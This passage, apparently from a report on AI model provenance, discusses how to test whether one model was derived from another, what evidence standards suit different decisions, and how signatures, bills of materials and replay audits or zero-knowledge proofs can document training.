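A test can miss even a listed ancestor if it is too many generations back, since scores such as Shang and colleagues' fall with each generation. A language model might also have gone through pruning, long further training and a merge, and each step would leave less signal for the test to detect. Researchers have mostly measured these changes one at a time, so there is little evidence about how often a test fails after several of them.

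For these reasons, a negative result cannot prove that a developer built a model from scratch. The developer has to support that claim with training records, as Upstage did.

### Do most developers hide the parent?

One could object that this caution is excessive, because concealment takes effort and most developers have no reason to bother. Publishers on Hugging Face openly declared all the parent–child links that Laufer and colleagues studied. Many failures to declare a parent are probably due to carelessness, since Cisco reports that organisations often fail to keep a clear record of how they modified a model. Ordinary tests should work well on these models.

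Removing a parent's traces just by training for longer is also expensive. Even Llemma's long extra training left the cosine far above the level for unrelated models. A company that trained for long enough to erase the resemblance would lose much of the money it saved by starting from someone else's weights.

Pruning reduced the cosine to the level seen between unrelated models, before any further training. Developers prune models to make them cheaper to run, so a model's ancestry can become hard to detect even though nobody wanted to hide it. Public listings include only the parents that people chose to declare, so we can't tell from them how many developers conceal a parent.

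Disputed models are not a random sample either. Suppose that 5% of derived models are disguised, and that a test finds none of these but 85% of the others. It would still find 81% of all derived models. If half of the derived models in licence disputes were disguised, it would find only about 43% of those. The objection is therefore strongest for a company making an inventory of its own models, where nobody gains by hiding a parent model, and weakest when a developer has denied using someone else's weights and would lose money if the denial proved false.

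## How strong must the evidence be for each decision?

A developer who denies using someone else's weights may be telling the truth. Answering a researcher who wrongly suspects an undeclared parent model takes the developer a few minutes, but a regulator's fine based on the same evidence may put it out of business.

### Cisco's evidence standard

The Model Provenance Constitution defines derivation and also specifies how to prove it. Cisco accepts evidence from three kinds of source:

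- official documentation in which the publisher names the parent and the method;
- a check of the models' files, by matching their hashes, comparing them layer by layer or re-running a script that reproduces the derivation;
- outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited.

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical.

Similar names and shared architecture do not prove that one model was built from another. Chang and colleagues add that statistical similarity is not enough by itself either, even when it is measured from the weights. Cisco likewise calls similarity "evidence, not causal proof." Models can be alike for other reasons, and a similarity score does not show which model came first.

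Cisco accepts layer-by-layer comparison but not statistical similarity, and the line between the two is unclear. If two models match almost perfectly across half a million weights, where unrelated models score near zero, they were not trained independently, though both may have been built from a third model. A sensible reading is that such a match can prove shared ancestry, but identifying the parent takes further evidence.

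Cisco labels a pair of models "provenance-independent" when proof is lacking. It reasons that a false match leads directly to an accusation or a security alert, while manual reviews and licence audits may still catch a missed derivation.

One objection is that this rewards publishers for hiding a model's parent. NVIDIA named the parents of its Qwen-based models, which establishes the link. A less honest publisher could leave the parent off the model card and refuse to share its checkpoints. If no outsider had published an analysis of the model, it would count as independent, even if it had the same similarity score as one of NVIDIA's Qwen-based models.

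Chang and colleagues reply that similarity can still "trigger further inquiry". That answers much of the objection, because the reviews and audits Cisco relies on only happen if someone has a reason to start them. But the label "provenance-independent" is misleading because it sounds like a finding that no link exists. "Unresolved", which Bin Adil and Aamir's tool uses for doubtful cases, would be more accurate. Cisco's default also suits accusations better than security work. A team searching for copies of a faulty model should treat a probable relative as related until someone has tested it for the fault.

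### Weighing the cost of a mistake

Let p be the probability that a suspicion is correct, B the benefit of acting if it is, and H the harm of acting if it is not. Acting is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

p > H / (H + B)

If a justified question does nine times as much good as an unjustified one does harm, it is worth asking whenever p, the probability that the model is a descendant, is above 10%. If wrongly fining a company is 19 times as bad as failing to fine a guilty one, p should be above 95% before a fine is imposed. A flagged model in the earlier screening example had a 46% chance of being a descendant, which would justify a question but not a fine.

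For a fine, p has to cover every part of the case against the company. An official might be 95% sure that a model was derived from another and 80% sure that this broke a rule. If the two judgments are independent, the chance that both are correct is 76%.

| Decision | What a test result alone supports | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a publisher about a model's parent | Asking, if the score is well above those of suitable controls | Nothing |
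| Correct a model card | A note, credited to the tester, that the model resembles another | The publisher's confirmation, or proof of the parent that meets Cisco's standard |
| Withdraw a model internally | A temporary withdrawal, if the suspected parent has a serious flaw | A test for the flaw in the model itself |
| Exclude a bidder | A request for training records | A definition of derivation in the tender, a second test and the bidder's answer |
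| Sue | Saving evidence and sending a letter | Evidence of which model came first, a legal right, a broken condition and a check for other agreements |
| Impose a penalty | Opening an investigation | An admission, or records and checkpoints that an examiner has verified, and a rule that was clear beforehand |

A company needs less evidence to withdraw a model internally than the disruption might suggest, because it accuses nobody and can reverse the decision. Switching off a little-used summarising tool for a week is easy, but DoorDash expected to need six months to replace one of its models. A company facing that much work should test for the flaw before it starts rebuilding.

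A buyer can avoid proving derivation by requiring every bidder to submit training records. It can then reject a bidder for failing to supply them, without claiming to know where the model came from. This is fair only if the tender included the requirement from the start.

A court may accept weaker evidence than Cisco does. In most American civil cases, the claimant has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. In copyright cases, courts can infer copying from similarity and evidence that the defendant had access to the original. Access should be easy to show for an open-weight model, since anyone can download it. If copyright covers weights at all, a strong weight match might therefore persuade a judge even if the two models would not count as linked under Cisco's Constitution.

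### A fair procedure

The examiner should choose the method and threshold before seeing any results. If a pair scored 0.68 on Cisco's tool, for example, someone who picked the threshold afterwards could defend either answer. The tool labels that score a "Weak Match", and its scan mode would list the pair because the default cut-off is 0.50. But Cisco's accuracy test used a threshold of 0.70, as Help Net Security reported, so it would have counted the same pair as unrelated.

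The examiner should also name the control models in advance and publish their scores as a baseline. Nikolić and colleagues build their test around such a baseline, while the accusation against Upstage rested on a similarity score without one. The examiner could also give all the models code names, so that whoever runs the test does not know which one is under suspicion.

A second party should then repeat the test, starting from the original model files rather than the first examiner's measurements. Both parties should record the software version and the files' hashes, to prove that they tested the same files. For a lawsuit or a penalty, the second party should also use a different kind of test, because repeating the same one would repeat any flaw in the method.

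The developer needs a chance to answer before anyone publishes a finding. It may have a private licence, as Cursor did, or be able to show that both models came from a common parent. Upstage answered within a day because it had kept its logs, but a small company may reasonably need several weeks to find old checkpoints.

Logs and checkpoints can reveal a developer's data and methods, so the examiner may have to inspect them in confidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a developer could send its full training record to a "mutually trusted data center", which would re-run parts of the training. That proposal is for agreements between countries, but two companies in a dispute could use the same arrangement. The examiner would report only the answer to the agreed question, such as whether training began from the licensor's weights.

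### What a signature proves

Developers can reduce the need for tests by keeping better records. The cheapest option is to sign the model's files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes the process. The publisher calculates a hash for each file, lists the hashes in a single document and signs it with a cryptographic key. A customer checks the signature, recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. If someone has changed even one weight since the signing, the hashes won't match.

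A valid signature proves who signed the files and that they are unchanged, but not how the model was trained. If a startup downloads another company's model, renames it and signs the files as its own, the signature is valid because the startup did release those files. Comparing hashes won't expose the copy either if the startup fine-tuned the model first, since any change to the weights produces a new hash.

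CoSAI says that signing also protects intellectual property, because a company that signs all its models can show that a model falsely released under its name is fake. But a startup in a provenance dispute has usually put its own name on another company's work instead.

A publisher can also sign a statement that describes how it made the model and names the parent. The statement can still be false, and CoSAI's remedy is for customers to stop trusting a publisher who lies. Even a false statement is useful evidence if it is signed, because the publisher cannot easily deny having made it. If every developer in a chain signs a statement that refers to the parent model's signature, a customer can trace the model back to the original, but the chain breaks if one developer leaves out the parent.

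CoSAI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and NVIDIA says it signs each version. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation that helped create the signing standard, has worked with Google to build the standard into the model-sharing site Kaggle. OpenSSF points out that without signatures, users of such sites cannot tell whether an uploaded model is what its training was meant to produce.

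### What a bill of materials proves

A model bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's parents and other components. It shows only what someone declared, but it gives an investigator specific claims to check, such as the parent's name and version.

Most public models lack the information for a good AI bill of materials. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a free tool to generate bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The average bill scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and none scored above 69. Licences appeared in 73% of the bills and datasets in 39%. Nearly all had a description, but only 0.2% had one that was more than placeholder text.

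Every bill received 20 points for basic entries such as the file format, which do not describe how the developer made the model, so the scores probably give publishers too much credit for these entries. The scores are probably also unfair to publishers in one respect, because the field for training information was empty in every bill. This information is unlikely to have been missing for all 97,940 models, so the tool probably failed to find it. The study also does not show how many publishers issue bills themselves, since the researchers generated all of them.

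For provenance, the larger problem is that no field in the researchers' results is specifically for the parent model. Many of the 269 top-scoring models were quantised or redistributed versions of well-known models such as Llama and Qwen. A derived model's bill can therefore look complete without recording its parent. Erfan and colleagues mention a tool, AIBoMGen, that writes and signs the bill during training. That should be more reliable than reconstructing the history from a web page afterwards.

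### Proving how a model was trained

The strongest records let someone check the training itself. In a replay audit, the developer saves checkpoints and publishes their hashes, so it cannot change them later. After the hashes are published, the examiner picks some stretches of training at random, re-runs them from the saved checkpoints and compares the results.

*SciCheck* (2026) takes its random numbers from a source that does not yet exist when the developer commits, such as the next block of a public blockchain, so the developer cannot prepare only the parts that the examiner will check. After each draw, the developer can delete the checkpoints that the examiner did not select to save storage.

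Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, calculate how likely such checks are to catch cheating. If k of N training steps are false and the examiner picks s different steps at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 steps and 10 checks, the chance is 5% for one false step, 23% for five and 41% for ten. To have a 90% chance of picking a single false step, the examiner would need to check 180 of the 200.

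The researchers tried to improve on this by checking more of the steps where the weights or the model's error changed unusually. Compared with purely random checks, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests for altered training settings. It took 38% longer in a test for skipped steps, which did not look unusual. The researchers set the number of checks knowing which steps were false, which a real examiner would not know.

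A replay audit can also miss the most important fact in a provenance dispute, which is whether the starting weights were copied. Suppose a company copies Qwen's weights, trains them honestly for 200 steps and commits to the record. Every step will replay correctly because the copying happened before the first one. Xia and colleagues note that a valid hash does not certify a model's history before a checkpoint. To test a claim that a model was built from scratch, the examiner therefore has to check the starting weights directly, for example by regenerating them from the random seed or confirming that they predict text no better than chance.

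A more careful cheater could start from genuine random weights and swap in the copied ones at a single step. Random checks would probably miss this, but the swap would usually change the weights far more than an ordinary step does. The examiner should compare successive checkpoints and always replay the training between those that differ most.

More exact replay audits take more computing time. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so even an honest re-run may not match the original exactly. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model whose training anyone can reproduce bit for bit, from the random start to the final weights. Its developers published the training data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. This precision made the core calculations several times slower than in a standard version.

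*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records a small fingerprint of the weights at every update and re-runs about 1% of the updates. For a model with 2 billion weights, this took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. The checker still needs the starting weights, and the fast version works only if the developer cannot tamper with the program that writes the record. Kimi K2.5 has about 500 times as many weights, so the overhead at that size is uncertain.

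A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing the data behind it. A developer could use one to prove its training calculations to an examiner while keeping the model's weights and training data secret, but generating the proof is very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier system takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image network with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days.

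Light fine-tuning is easier to prove because it changes far fewer weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of about 17 to 31 seconds per step, or roughly two to four days for 10,000 steps. Checking the finished proof takes less than a fifth of a second. A company could use this method to prove that it fine-tuned the parent model it named, but the proof would not cover how the parent's developer trained it.

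To save computation, Liang and colleagues prove only how well the finished model performs on texts the auditor chooses, instead of proving each step. They estimate that the proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, based on the total time for separate parts of the calculation. But a copied model would pass as easily as an original one, and they warn against treating their certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

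### Secrecy, small developers and the choice of examiner

A developer's training data and methods may be its most valuable secrets, particularly if it has already published the weights. Replay audits expose some of these secrets to the examiner, while zero-knowledge proofs protect them but require too much computation for most large models. For now, the best compromise is usually to let a neutral examiner see a few early checkpoints and the surrounding logs. If a developer refuses, a buyer can choose another supplier and a court can order disclosure. A regulator with the power to demand records should penalise the refusal but not treat it as proof that the model was derived from another, because an innocent company may also have secrets to protect.

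Keeping full records can be a serious burden. A complete checkpoint includes the weights and the running averages that the training software uses. At 12 bytes per weight, each checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 84 gigabytes, so 100 of them take 8.4 terabytes. A small team might reasonably delete most of its checkpoints after release, and this should not count against the team unless it had agreed to keep them.

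The duty to keep records should therefore depend on what the developer claims and what it receives in return. It is fair to ask a team that takes public money to build a model from scratch for logs and checkpoints. A hobbyist who fine-tunes Llama should only have to name it as the parent, which takes one line on the model card. Small developers can also check whether a model they plan to build on has an undeclared parent, since Cisco's tool is free and runs without a graphics processor.

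Anyone, including a licensor or a rival, can run a first test as long as others can repeat it. For exclusions, lawsuits and penalties, the examiner should have no stake in the result. That rules out both companies in the dispute, and a firm that sells provenance tests should disclose its interest. The two sides could jointly choose a university laboratory or technical expert and agree on the fee before the test begins. Xia and colleagues assume that the examiner is not secretly working with the developer, and their sealed records offer no protection if it is.
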